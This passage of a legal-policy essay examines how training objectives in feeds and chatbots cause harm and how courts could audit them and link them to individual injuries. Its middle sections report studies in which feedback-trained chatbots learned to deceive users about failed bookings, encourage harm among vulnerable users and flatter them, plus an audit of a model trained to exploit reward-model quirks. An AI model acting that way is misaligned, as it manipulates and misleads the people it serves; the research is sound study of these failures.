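It is also unclear whether these clicks had influenced the restored version. *GPT 4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, a commentary on the episode, quotes the former OpenAI researcher Ryan Lowe, who understood the April update to be the first with an additional reward based on them and called any use of thumbs-up data risky. But in its first account, OpenAI described clicks as one of the signals it uses to teach its models in general. If earlier versions had learned from clicks in some other way, the rollback reduced the clicks' influence without ending it. That could matter to Allan Brooks, who used the restored version.

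### Training on users' reactions

Five months before OpenAI's update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed what could go wrong with a reward based on thumbs-up clicks. The researchers started with a small Llama chatbot that Meta had already trained to be safe. A language model simulated the users and rated the chatbot's replies. The researchers trained the chatbot on these ratings, collected ratings of the new version, and repeated the process.

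In one scenario, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to take drugs or commit violence, and approved if it encouraged them. In another, the chatbot tried to book a ticket and failed, but the user couldn't see the error. Within a few rounds of training, the chatbot was encouraging the harmful behaviour and telling users that failed bookings had succeeded, though the original version had rarely done either.

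That result partly reflects the experiment's design, because the simulated users rewarded harmful replies. Williams and colleagues therefore made only 2% of the therapy users reward encouragement, while the rest preferred sound advice. The chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour among the susceptible 2% and continued to give the others appropriate advice. It could identify the susceptible users from background descriptions that implied, for example, that a user was gullible or depended on the therapist. It also targeted them when the descriptions did not mention gullibility.

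Average results can hide such behaviour. When 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot scored no differently from the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. A company's good benchmark scores would therefore be weak evidence of how its chatbot treated one vulnerable person. The problem would still be a design fault, even though only a few people would see its effects.

Williams and colleagues point out that a chatbot trained on users' reactions can learn to tailor its replies to please individual users, a risk that training on paid raters usually does not carry. A chatbot normally has no information about the paid rater who will judge its answer, so it can learn only what pleases raters on average. When users rate their own conversations, the chatbot can use what they reveal about themselves to help predict which replies will please them.

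The experiment involved no real users, partly for ethical reasons, and the conversations lasted only one or two turns. Training on conversations of up to ten turns was too unstable to increase the harm. The experiment shows that optimisation can lead a chatbot to identify a small group of people whose approval it can win by harming them. It does not show whether real users' clicks contain enough of this pattern to produce the same behaviour, but companies hold the data that could answer that question.

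Some companies openly train chatbots to keep people talking. Williams and colleagues cite the example of Chai Research, which runs a companion chatbot app and published a 2023 paper on rewarding chatbots for engagement. A plaintiff suing over a chatbot trained this way could prove its training objective from the company's own publication, without inferring it from the chatbot's behaviour. But longer sessions alone would not prove harm, just as they don't for feeds in Kleinberg and colleagues' model.

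A chatbot can also learn to please people other than its user. In *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), two small models wrote sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. Twenty simulated people with different personalities chose between pairs of messages, and the researchers trained each model on the winning messages. In one version of the training, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. The table shows the percentage of messages with each fault before and after this version of the training.

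| Messages | Fault | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales pitches | Misrepresenting the product | 0.91 → 1.27 | 2.28 → 2.60 |
| Election messages | Disinformation | 5.70 → 7.23 | 5.08 → 6.41 |
| Social media posts | Encouraging harmful behaviour | 1.60 → 1.86 | 0.98 → 1.37 |
| Social media posts | Disinformation | 1.66 → 4.79 | 7.78 → 5.53 |

Most faults became more common after training, even though the models' instructions told them to stay truthful. One trained model described a watch case as silicone, though the product description did not mention the material. The training also made the messages more popular. Real people preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions to the original model's in 56% of 925 comparisons.

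These results are weaker than they may first appear. Disinformation rose by 189% in Qwen's posts, but from a very low starting point, and it fell in Llama's. Qwen's sales pitches became less accurate but won barely more than half of their contests against the original model's. El and Zou compared the trained models with untrained ones, so the extra training itself may have caused some of the change, rather than the audience's preferences. Training another copy on randomly picked messages would help separate the two effects.

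### Warmth, instructions and memory

For *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) rewrote chatbot replies from real conversations in a warmer style, aiming to keep the content the same. They then trained five models, including GPT-4o, to imitate the rewritten replies. After this training, the models' error rates on factual and medical questions were 7.4 percentage points higher on average. The difference grew to 11 points when the user stated a false belief, and to 11.9 when the user expressed sadness. In one example, a warm model sympathized with a user who felt down and agreed with them that the Earth was flat.

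The researchers also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, so extra training alone doesn't explain the warm models' mistakes. With one exception, the warm models did about as well as the originals on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, so a company that relied on those tests could miss the problem.

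The models were trained only to imitate examples, without an approval objective. A company can therefore make its chatbot more sycophantic just by choosing a friendlier style. An approval objective might indirectly have the same effect if people rate warm replies higher, though Ibrahim and colleagues did not test that.

Instructions can have a similar effect without any training. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), an earlier version of the study, two of the models received a system prompt with instructions to be warm. When users stated false beliefs, errors rose by as much as 14 points in one model and 12 in the other. The effects were generally smaller and less consistent than those of training. McLaughlin's explanation of the GPT-4o episode is therefore plausible, and a court would need the system prompt in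 use at the time as well as the reward signals.

Memory is another possible cause. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models questionable claims, with and without a paragraph describing the user who made them. Adding the description increased inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average. A description of somebody else made little difference. A long, unrelated conversation about science and mathematics slightly reduced agreement, so the added length did not cause the increase. The users were fictional and the researchers had written the claims to invite agreement, so the figures do not measure how often this happens in practice. OpenAI had also seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

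Memory can change a chatbot's replies while the objective stays the same, so it is a rival explanation for an injury, but it may also work together with the objective. The same kind of description raised inappropriate agreement by 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus and by 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini, so how strongly a model responds to it depends on how the company built the model. In Williams and colleagues' experiment, the chatbot learned from the reward itself to use personal details against the user. If a memory feature supplies such details to a chatbot with that tendency, removing either the memory or the reward might prevent the harm, and a plaintiff could reasonably blame both.

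### Why people like replies that mislead them

The evidence gives little reason to expect that people would stop approving of flattery once they saw what it did to them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, compared people advised about a personal conflict by a sycophantic chatbot with people advised by a less agreeable one. Those who received sycophantic advice were less willing to take steps to repair the conflict, but they trusted the chatbot more, rated its replies more highly and said they were more likely to use it again.

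One possible reason is that the sycophantic replies mentioned the other person less often and discussed that person's point of view less. A user who reads only a sympathetic account of their own side may have no reason to notice anything is missing. Cheng and colleagues suggest that anyone can be susceptible, which makes it harder to attribute the problem to a few unusually fragile users.

The effect on ratings matters for a claim about the objective because, if worse advice earns higher ratings, collecting more ratings will not correct the chatbot. An objective based on return visits may reward the same replies. The study measured what people intended to do after receiving advice, not what they did months later. It concerned ordinary quarrels, which are very different from delusions or suicide.

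### What the alternatives would cost

The simplest alternative is to stop training on users' clicks. A company would lose some useful information, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, according to OpenAI. But the company's staff could still read the conversations users disliked and decide what to change. Ending the training on clicks would remove the reward for pleasing individual users, but not any sycophancy from earlier training.

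In April 2025, OpenAI planned to keep using feedback and give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help when users come to regret a flattering reply, for example because a business fails, but it may not if they never find out that the reply misled them. Cheng and colleagues' participants expected to return to the sycophantic chatbot, so a company would have to measure something other than whether people come back.

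Williams and colleagues tried two safeguards against a bad reward, and neither worked reliably. They mixed general safety examples into their therapy chatbot's training data, up to 75% of the total. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, although it improved the chatbot's scores on the standard tests. They also had another model remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but the booking chatbot then learned to talk customers out of travelling instead of falsely telling them their tickets were booked. A defendant arguing that filters made its reward safe would need to show that they worked on the behaviour in dispute.

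Penalising sycophancy directly looks more promising. Shapira and colleagues' correction does this in theory. Sharma and colleagues tried a simpler method, adding a user request for truthful answers to each conversation before their reward model scored it. The altered scoring consistently selected less sycophantic replies than the original. Adding a few lines of text is easy, so a company would find it hard to call the change impractical. The gain may be small, though. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' experiment, criteria that discouraged values such as supportiveness reduced inappropriate agreement by only about one point compared with neutral criteria.

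A more radical option is to reward results, such as whether a business survives or a patient recovers. Kazeev and Phan favour this approach but warn that it could teach a chatbot to tell helpful lies, such as exaggerating a treatment's benefits, which may persuade a patient to keep taking it. They would therefore require the chatbot to be honest whatever the result. For a conversation like Brooks's, a company would also have to decide which result to measure and then wait for it, whereas a click is available immediately.

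Some current chatbots very rarely agree inappropriately. Without any description of the user, the rates among Bhattacharjee and colleagues' 14 models ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%, with some Claude models close to zero. Low rates are therefore technically possible in a commercial product. But the models differ in much more than their objectives, so the comparison doesn't show which change a defendant should have made. After the rollback, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release. These changes to how it checks models could reduce harm even if the rewards stayed the same.

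None of these experiments measured how many customers a company would lose by making its chatbot less flattering. It could lose some, since people told Cheng and colleagues that they preferred the sycophantic version and would be more likely to return to it. Under California's risk-benefit test, a company could present that preference as a benefit of its design. The plaintiff would answer that people valued the advice because they thought it was sound, and that jurors should give little weight to satisfaction based on a mistake.

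## Audits that compare a system with an altered version of itself

A counterfactual audit compares how a system behaves with how it would have behaved if one chosen element had been different. Auditors with more access can come closer to changing only the objective.

### Testing a feed from outside

An auditor can open accounts and have software operate them without the platform's help. Suppose two scripted accounts give the same age and location and watch the same videos, except that one finishes every dieting video and the other skips them. If the feeds of many such pairs differ in the same way, the platform is responding to that difference in viewing. But real teenagers may not use the app as the script does, and the platform uses the same objective for both accounts, so the comparison doesn't show how a different objective would change their feeds.

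Data donation uses real people's behaviour. People hand over their viewing histories or let a research firm record their browsing, and the auditor looks for changes over time. These records often include what people watched but not the recommendations they ignored. If someone's viewing became more extreme, the recommendations may have led them to that content, or they may have searched for it themselves.

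Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, combined the two methods to separate YouTube's recommendations from users' choices:

1. From a panel of 87,988 Americans whose desktop browsing a research firm had recorded, they selected 125 viewing histories of 120 videos each. They deliberately included many heavy viewers of far-right channels.
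2. For each history, four logged-in bots watched the person's first 60 videos, so YouTube had the same information about all four.
3. One bot then watched the next 60 videos that the person had really watched. The other three followed fixed rules: always take the top video in the sidebar, take a random one from the sidebar, or take a random one from the homepage.
4. The researchers scored the partisanship of each video's channel and compared the bots. They ran most of the tests several times, because YouTube's recommendations vary by chance.

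On average, the bots that relied on recommendations watched less partisan videos than the bot that copied the person. The gap was small for viewers of mainstream news and largest for the heaviest far-right viewers. In a second experiment, bots watched 30 far-right videos and then switched to videos from a mainstream viewer's history. Far-right videos disappeared from the sidebar after another 30 to 40 videos, though a few remained on the homepage after 90.

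The findings of Hosseinmardi and colleagues are good evidence that YouTube's recommendations were not, on average, pulling people towards partisan extremes in early 2023. They are weaker evidence that people's own tastes explain what they watched, because YouTube had already been recommending videos to the people whose histories the bots copied. The researchers also compressed months of viewing into two or three days. YouTube had changed its algorithm in 2019, and the researchers say testing the older system would require recreating it, which they believe is impossible.

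The bots did not compare two objectives either, but an expert could adapt the method for the 15-year-old with the eating disorder. Bots could copy her first month on the app and then watch whatever came next. If they received as many dieting videos as she did, her own searches would be a poor explanation for what she watched after that month.

*Experiments are the Best Kind of Transparency* (Thorburn, Stray and Bengani, 2024) describes the limits of other outside methods that come closer to changing the ranking itself. Browser extensions miss mobile apps, which by some estimates account for more than 80% of social media use. Switching a platform's own settings tests only the alternatives the company already offers. Natural experiments, such as comparing places that got a platform at different times, can reveal harm but usually concern the whole product. *Moving towards informative and actionable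 social media research* (2025) finds a fairly consistent and worrying pattern in such studies, including more hate crimes and less trust, although the wider literature has not reached a consensus.

### Cen and Shah's statistical test

An auditor who finds a difference between two feeds has to decide whether it is larger than chance would produce. Cen and Shah (2020), in *Regulating algorithmic filtering on social media*, propose a test that needs only black-box access. The auditor gives the ranking system chosen inputs and observes the resulting feeds, without seeing the code. The inputs come in pairs for which a regulation requires similar feeds. For example, a rule might require that two hypothetical users who differ only in their politics see similar medical articles about COVID-19.

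The test treats a feed as m posts drawn at random from a distribution, which r numbers describe. The auditor estimates those numbers for each feed, using the most precise method that is right on average, and calls the estimates θ₁ and θ₂. The platform fails if:

(θ₁ − θ₂)ᵀ I(θ₁) (θ₁ − θ₂) ≥ (2/m) × χ²ᵣ(1 − ε)

Here ε is the false-alarm rate the auditor will accept, and χ²ᵣ(1 − ε) is the matching cut-off from a standard statistical table. I is the Fisher information, which measures how easily the numbers behind a feed can be inferred from its posts. I is smaller when the posts within a feed vary more.

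Suppose the auditor scores 50 videos in each feed from 0 to 10 for how strongly they promote extreme dieting, and compares only the averages. If ε is 5%, the cut-off is 3.84, and the platform fails if the averages differ by at least 0.39 times the standard deviation within a feed, where 0.39 is √(2 × 3.84/50). With a standard deviation of 2.5, the limit is 0.98, so feeds averaging 4.2 and 3.0 would fail because they differ by 1.2.

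Cen and Shah prove that, as the number of posts grows, the chance of wrongly failing a platform that treats the two inputs alike is at most ε. When a single number describes the feed, the test also becomes as good at detecting real differences as any unbiased test with the same rate of false alarms. They connect the test to users' behaviour through a hypothetical "most gullible user", whose beliefs depend entirely on the feed. If even this user would form indistinguishable beliefs from the two feeds, their model implies that nobody could tell from a user's decisions which feed the user had seen.

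The proof assumes that each post is an independent draw, but many feeds avoid showing similar posts in a row. The limit on false alarms also applies to only one pair at a time. If one failed test were enough to fail a platform, an auditor who tested 100 independent pairs at the 5% level would almost certainly fail a platform that treated both members of every pair alike. Cen and Shah therefore let the auditor tolerate a set share of failed tests.

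A platform can also pass by making its feeds more varied. If the standard deviation in the example rises to 3.5, the limit becomes 1.37 and the same two averages pass. Cen and Shah see this as an advantage because it gives companies a reason to show more diverse content. But a company could add variety by mixing harmless videos with even more extreme dieting videos, which could make the feed more dangerous for the 15-year-old.

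*A User-Driven Framework for Regulating and Auditing Social Media* (Cen, Mądry and Shah, 2023) compares each user's feed with a baseline, such as posts from the accounts the user follows, in date order. *Mathematical Framework for Online Social Media Auditing* (2022) makes a similar comparison and has the auditor fix the sample size in advance, so the auditor can't stop sampling as soon as the results look bad.

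If a platform fails such a test, its selection differs from the baseline, but the engagement weights may not be the cause, since the company may also remove spam or promote its partners. A platform could also pass with an unsafe feed because, as Cen and colleagues accept, a user who enjoys conspiracy theories will have them in the baseline too. The feed can also alter the baseline itself, since Gauthier and colleagues found in an experiment on X that an algorithmic feed can change which accounts people follow.

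### Changing a feed from inside

In an A/B test, a platform gives a change to randomly chosen users and compares them with users who don't get it. Large platforms run hundreds of these tests every week, according to Thorburn and colleagues. The documents that Haugen leaked mention one that compared ranking posts by engagement with ranking them by date. Old test results can be excellent evidence because they record how real users responded to another formula at the time.

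The records must identify which users received which version. Lubin and Gilbert (2023), in *How to Assess Platform Impact on Mental Health and Civic Norms*, compare platform data without this information to a drug trial that doesn't reveal who took the placebo. Even complete records may be of little use if the company measured clicks but never asked users about their mood or eating. A test lasting a few weeks is also unlikely to detect an illness that takes months to develop.

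A holdout, in which the company keeps a randomly chosen group on an older or different version, can run for much longer, often six months or a year. The comparison isolates the effect of changing the objective if the holdout keeps the old ranking formula and the app is otherwise the same for everyone. If the holdout also misses new notifications and a redesigned video player, the comparison measures the combined effect of all three changes.

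If the company has kept the candidate posts and its predictions from each visit, an engineer can re-rank the posts with different weights and see which would have come first, without experimenting on users. This takes little work and can use the injured person's own sessions. But if an earlier stage of the system chose the candidates based on predicted engagement, a better post may never have been among them. The results also become less reliable with each visit because, for example, a girl who saw fewer dieting videos on Monday would have given the system different data by Tuesday.

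An experiment on users can also go wrong because people influence one another. Suppose a new formula rewards anger, and the share of angry posts rises from 10% to 16% among the users who get it. Writers respond by posting more angrily everywhere, so the share also rises in the comparison group, to 13%. The experiment measures an effect of 3 points, though the formula has raised the share by 6. The company can reduce the problem by giving everyone in a city or group of friends the same formula, but it then has fewer independent units to compare, which widens the margin of error.

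A shared prediction model can cause a similar error. If the company retrains one model on data from both groups, the new formula also changes the data behind the old formula's predictions. Each group needs its own copy of the model, trained only on that group's data. Otherwise the experiment leaves out part of the feedback loop, which may be the main reason the objective does harm.

### Changing a chatbot from inside

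Chatbot companies usually save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. An auditor can give the same prompts to the checkpoints from just before and just after preference training and compare the answers, as Yang and colleagues did with three small models. The comparison measures the effect of the whole stage, including the training prompts and method, so it can't show which part of the reward was responsible.

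An auditor can also have the reward model score flattering and frank answers, as Sharma and colleagues did with Claude 2's reward model. A higher score for flattery doesn't prove that the chatbot learned to flatter, because other reward signals may have held the behaviour back. OpenAI believes one such signal did this before April 2025.

The strongest test is an ablation, which means retraining the system with one element removed or changed and the rest held fixed. To test the thumbs-up signal, the company or a court's expert would:

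1. Start every run from the checkpoint saved just before the reward stage.
2. Keep the prompts, the number of training steps and the penalty for departing from earlier behaviour the same.
3. Train some copies with the full reward and others with the weight on thumbs-up clicks set to zero.
4. Train further copies with the clicks shuffled at random among replies. This keeps the extra signal but removes any information about what users liked.
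5. Give all the finished models test prompts chosen in advance, and have graders who don't know which model wrote each reply decide whether it is sycophantic.

Suppose the model trained with the signal gives sycophantic replies to 20% of 1,000 prompts, and the model trained without it does so on 12% of another 1,000. The gap is 8 percentage points. The margin of error at 95% confidence is:

1.96 × √(0.20 × 0.80/1,000 + 0.12 × 0.88/1,000) ≈ 0.032

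The gap is therefore 8 points, plus or minus about 3, and is very unlikely to be due to chance in the choice of prompts. A lawyer might blame the signal on this evidence alone.

That would be premature, because the calculation covers only these two models. Training also involves chance, for example in the order of the data and the answers the model happens to try, so two runs with the same objective can produce models that differ by several points. Testing a million prompts would measure the difference between the two models very precisely but would not show whether the objective caused it. Suppose the company repeats each kind of training four more times.

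| Sycophantic replies (%) | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the thumbs-up signal | 20 | 14 | 17 | 11 | 18 | 16 |
| Without it | 12 | 15 | 9 | 13 | 11 | 12 |

The average gap is now 4 points, with a margin of error of about 4.5 points, calculated from the variation between runs. The first pair of runs exaggerated the difference, and the evidence no longer rules out a gap of zero. Twenty runs of each kind with the same spread would reduce the margin to about 2 points. That would be very expensive for a large commercial model, though starting from a saved checkpoint avoids repeating pretraining. An expert could use smaller models instead, but the company would argue that its own model behaves differently.

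An ablation can also miss an interaction. If clicks cause trouble only when the chatbot remembers past conversations, a test with memory off will not detect it. The expert should test each model with memory on and off.

Some auditors look for a fault without knowing what it is. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere trained a model to exploit supposed quirks of reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then asked four teams to investigate the model without telling them about this training. The three teams with access to the model's weights (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and its training data found the hidden objective, but the fourth, which could only send the model prompts, did not.

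Automated auditors have since attempted similar puzzles. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), Anthropic researchers reported that an AI agent solved the original puzzle in 13% of attempts, and in 42% when they pooled the findings of many attempts. *AuditBench* (2026) provides 56 models that have hidden behaviours, including sycophantic deference. Its AI investigator did best with tools that only prompt a model, so access to the weights does not always determine whether an audit succeeds.

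These audits can show that a model behaves as if it were pursuing flattery or high scores. They don't establish what the company rewarded, because a model can learn a goal that its developers never set. Marks and colleagues, for example, planted a goal in their model partly with invented documents about reward models. A plaintiff could use such an audit to decide which reward signal to test, but would then need the company's training records or an ablation to connect the behaviour to the training objective.

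### Old versions and lost records

By the time a case reaches court, the company has usually replaced the system that the injured person used, and testing today's chatbot reveals little about the one from two years ago. If the company has deleted the old checkpoint, an expert could retrain a model from the same data and code. The new model would not be identical, so it couldn't reliably reproduce the replies that Allan Brooks received. It could still be good evidence about whether the objective was defective, since that claim concerns what this kind of training tends to produce.

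A feed is harder to restore. Its old ranking depended on posts that people have since deleted and on predictions from models retrained many times. An auditor would need the following records:

| Record | Use |
|---|---|
| Every ranking formula and set of reward weights, with the dates and users it applied to | Establishing what the system maximised when the person used it |
| Checkpoints from before and after each training stage, and the reward models | Comparing stages and probing the reward |
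| Training data, code, settings and random seeds | Retraining with one element changed |
| Candidate posts and predictions, including posts the user never saw | Re-ranking under other weights |
| System prompts, memory contents and feature settings | Checking rival explanations |
| Results of A/B tests and holdouts, including who received which version | Finding out what alternatives did |
| Launch decisions and reasons for rejecting safer designs | Judging what the company knew and could have done |
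| The person's own log of outputs and the versions that produced them | Connecting the audit to the injury |

A company can't reasonably keep every candidate post for every user forever, but it could keep a random sample, along with the full records of anyone who has complained or sued. The other items on the list are much smaller, and a court could require the company to preserve them as soon as a case begins.

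*Designing Technology Remedies* (Chapman, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) recommends that courts make companies keep records of the tests behind their safety statements and, where relevant, their reasons for not adopting alternative designs. Three of the organisation's staff wrote it with a researcher at the University of Southern California and a lawyers' group that represents people suing chatbot companies. The paper also reports that companies are cutting research into harm because plaintiffs use it as evidence. A duty to preserve records could make this worse. A company that never runs a test has nothing to preserve, so courts would also need to require some testing.

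### Mandatory holdouts for health

Nathaniel Lubin, a former director of digital strategy in the Obama White House, has proposed such testing with several groups of co-authors. In *Accountability Infrastructure*, Lubin and Gilbert (2023) propose adding health questions to the A/B tests and holdouts that companies already use to measure engagement. These could include a two-question screen for depression or a five-question one for eating disorders. Duties would grow with a product's size, from a written plan at 1 million monthly users to monthly assessments at 100 million. If users of the current product did worse than a holdout drawn from the whole user base, the company would return to the last tested version.

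*Social Media Harm Abatement* (Lubin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) turned this into a plan that a court could order or the parties could adopt in a settlement. A "universal holdout" group would receive no product updates, except those that would be unethical to withhold, for a period matching the company's development cycle, typically six or twelve months. Outside researchers appointed by the court would see the company's experiments and its teams' targets. They would also survey users of several platforms themselves, without needing the company's cooperation. User-level data could stay on the company's systems, with only totals made public.

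Lubin and colleagues want surveys because companies often count only posts that break their rules. Facebook reported that content violating its bullying and harassment policy made up 0.08% of views, while 11% of 13- to 15-year-olds in surveys said they had been bullied in the previous week. Both figures could be correct, because a teenager who views 1,000 posts a week would, at that rate, see a violating post most weeks.

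The plan also includes separate results for the heaviest users, such as the top 1% or 0.1%. *Why New Mexico v. Meta Matters* (Lubin, 2026) argues that averages hide the most severe harm because a small minority accounts for so much of the use. Lubin was an expert witness for the state in that case, but simple arithmetic supports his argument.

Suppose an app has 20 million teenage users, and the company withholds updates from 1% of them (200,000) for comparison. Without the updates, 10% of users screen positive for an eating disorder. The updates raise this to 12% among the heaviest 1% of users and affect nobody else. The increase across all users is 0.02 percentage points, far below the comparison's margin of error of 0.13 points, even if everyone answers the screening survey. The company could honestly report that it had found no effect. Comparing only the heaviest 1% of users in each group,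 including 2,000 without the updates, would show an increase of 2 points with a margin of error of 1.3.

The researchers would have to identify the heaviest users by how much they used the system before the holdout began. If the updates turn some people into heavy users, grouping people by later use would compare different kinds of people and lose the benefit of random assignment.

Chapman and colleagues would require holdouts of at least 12 months and extend them to chatbot companies. They think attorneys general and regulators are better placed than private plaintiffs to supervise this measurement, because it takes years. In Tech Policy Press' *Assessing the Landmark Meta Settlement*, one early critic could find no provision in the settlement for monitoring Meta's internal data.

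The universal holdout has a more basic limitation for testing a claim about the objective, because it measures only the effects of changes made after it starts. If a platform adopted a harmful engagement objective before the holdout began, the holdout group and everyone else will both have it, and the comparison may find no difference. Testing that objective would require ranking posts for some users with a different formula while still giving them every other update. Thorburn and colleagues warn that a US law forcing a platform to rank posts differently, even for an experiment, could violate the First Amendment. A company could still agree to such a test in a settlement, and its engineers already know how to run one.

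## From an average effect to one person's injury

Suppose an audit shows that a ranking formula raised the rate of eating disorders among an app's heaviest teenage users from 10% to 12%. Among 600 such users, 72 are ill, and about 60 of them would have been ill under another formula too. The formula caused the other 12 or so cases, but the audit can't show which ones they are. Each of the 72 can show that the formula harms people, but to win damages she has to show that it probably caused her own illness.

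Lawyers distinguish general causation, which means that a product can cause a kind of harm, from specific causation, which means that it caused a particular person's harm. In the Los Angeles County Superior Court's *Social Media Cases* (2025), Judge Carolyn Kuhl, who oversees the coordinated California lawsuits, explained that a general causation expert doesn't have to say what injured a particular plaintiff, or that social media is the only possible cause of such injuries. A specific causation expert does have to know how much the plaintiff used the product and what else might have made her ill.

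### But-for causes and substantial factors

A but-for cause is one without which the harm would not have happened. Many American courts ask whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor", meaning that it contributed to the harm in more than a trivial way. According to PBS, K.G.M. had to meet only the substantial-factor test. In California, that test usually still requires a but-for cause, because the standard instructions usually tell jurors that conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have happened without it. The test mainly prevents a company from escaping liability just because something else also contributed.

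The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) applied a similar rule in a Kentucky school district's case. The companies' conduct did not have to be the main cause. Circumstantial evidence could prove causation, but it had to show that the conduct was a probable cause and not merely a possible one.

Making an existing illness worse also counts as harm. ByteDance, then TikTok's owner, argued that K.G.M. had mental health problems before she joined TikTok. In the Los Angeles County Superior Court's *Minute Order* (2025), Kuhl answered that jurors would have to decide whether TikTok had added to those problems. If the claim were about a training objective, jurors would have to decide whether the plaintiff would have been healthier using the same app with a different objective.

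### Why lawyers look for a doubled risk

Relative risk is the risk among people exposed to something divided by the risk among similar people who were not. It gives the share of cases among the exposed that would not have occurred without the exposure:

attributable fraction = (relative risk − 1) / relative risk

In the opening example, the relative risk is 1.2 and the fraction is one-sixth, or 12 of the 72. A civil plaintiff usually has to show that her claim is more likely true than not. The fraction reaches 50% when the relative risk is 2, so some courts have treated a doubled risk as a threshold for proving specific causation from group data.

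The step from a group to a person depends on several assumptions:

- The extra risk comes from the exposure, and not from whatever led people to it.
- The exposure adds cases without preventing any or bringing forward cases that would have occurred later. If a feed makes girls ill at 14 who would otherwise have fallen ill at 16, a study that counts cases at 18 will find no extra risk, though the feed hurt every one of them.
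- The plaintiff resembles the average exposed person in the study.
- The study measured the exposure that she blames.

California does not require a doubled risk before an expert can testify. Kuhl relied on *Garner v. BNSF Railway* (2024), where an expert blamed a railway worker's lymphoma on diesel exhaust. The expert estimated that the worker's level of exposure would cause between 2,864 and 3,875 extra cancers per million people. About 400,000 of every million Americans develop cancer in their lifetimes, so the relative risk for cancer overall was only about 1.01. The appeals court still held that jurors should hear his testimony, because he had given a reasonable scientific explanation for his opinion.

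### The New Mexico estimates

The best-known attributable fractions for social media come from Zachary Ward, a health and decision scientist who testified for New Mexico against Meta. According to the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), he analysed a 2023 survey of the state's students, adjusted for other influences it recorded, and reviewed the medical literature. He concluded that 26% of young people with symptoms of depression would not have had them without social media.

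The last column of this table converts his figures into relative risks, assuming that all the affected children used social media.

| Problem | Share Ward attributed to social media | Implied relative risk |
|---|---|---|
| Less than eight hours' sleep | 15% | 1.18 |
| Symptoms of anxiety | 20% | 1.25 |
| At least one risk factor for suicide | 22% | 1.28 |
| Symptoms of depression | 26% | 1.35 |
| Disordered eating, middle school only | 40% | 1.67 |

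If Ward is right, 2,600 of every 10,000 young people with symptoms of depression have them because of social media. A state doesn't need to know which 2,600, because it is suing over the burden on its schools and clinics, and the court held Meta responsible for contributing to that burden. But if all 10,000 sued separately with no other evidence, each would have about a 26% chance of being one of the 2,600. A court that required a probability above 50% would reject every claim, including the 2,600 valid ones.

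Allowing for non-users changes this very little. If only 80% of the depressed young people had used social media, the fraction among users would be 26/80, or about 33%. The fraction would pass 50% only if nearly half of the depressed young people had never used social media, but the court found that the vast majority of young people in the state use it.

Ward compared social media with no social media, and he included every platform, not only Meta's. His estimate therefore can't show what a different objective would have done. Suppose 10% of teenagers would be depressed without social media and 13.5% are depressed with it, so that social media accounts for about 26% of cases, as Ward estimated. If a safer objective would have lowered the rate to 12.5%, the choice of objective accounts for 1 of the 13.5 percentage points, or about 7% of cases.

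The objective can also have a larger effect than the product as a whole. Suppose 10% of teenagers would be depressed with no app, 10% with the existing app, and 8% if the app had a better objective and helped them make friends. Comparing the existing app with no app would show no harm, yet its objective would be responsible for a fifth of the cases. In New Mexico, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan testified that Meta could optimise for well-being or for what users say they value, but the court's findings don't estimate how many cases this would prevent.

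Justin McCrary, an expert for Meta, criticised Ward's analysis. Three other Meta experts, Laurence Steinberg, Randy Auerbach and Michael Baiocchi, testified that studies had not definitively established that social media causes mental health problems. The judge, Bryan Biedscheid, called McCrary's own presentation of the data incomplete and the other three experts' approach too restrictive. He preferred to consider all the evidence together, and noted that none of the three regularly treats patients.

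That answer doesn't remove the survey's main weakness, which is that students were questioned only once. Depressed teenagers may turn to their phones because they are depressed, and Ward could adjust only for influences the survey recorded. But the judgment doesn't depend entirely on his percentages. Biedscheid wrote that, even without them, Meta's engagement practices would very probably increase anxiety, depression and lost sleep. Meta says it will appeal, according to Lubin.

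### Experiments on quitting, and on talking to chatbots

Random assignment avoids the problem that people who choose to use social media may differ from those who don't. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues paid randomly chosen Facebook users to leave the site for four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. These users' reported well-being rose by 0.09 standard deviations.

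A much larger study took place before the 2020 election. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues reported in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (2025) that people who deactivated their accounts for six weeks felt better than people who did so for one week, by 0.06 standard deviations on Facebook and 0.04 on Instagram. An exploratory analysis suggested that the Instagram effect came mainly from women under 25.

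Small shifts like these can still produce some illness. Suppose emotional distress follows a bell curve, the worst-off 10% count as ill, and an app moves everyone 0.06 standard deviations towards greater distress. The share who are ill rises to about 11.1%, which is one extra case for every nine that would have occurred anyway. That would matter for public health, but it is much less than a doubling of the risk. These trials studied adults and measured mood, not diagnosed illness.

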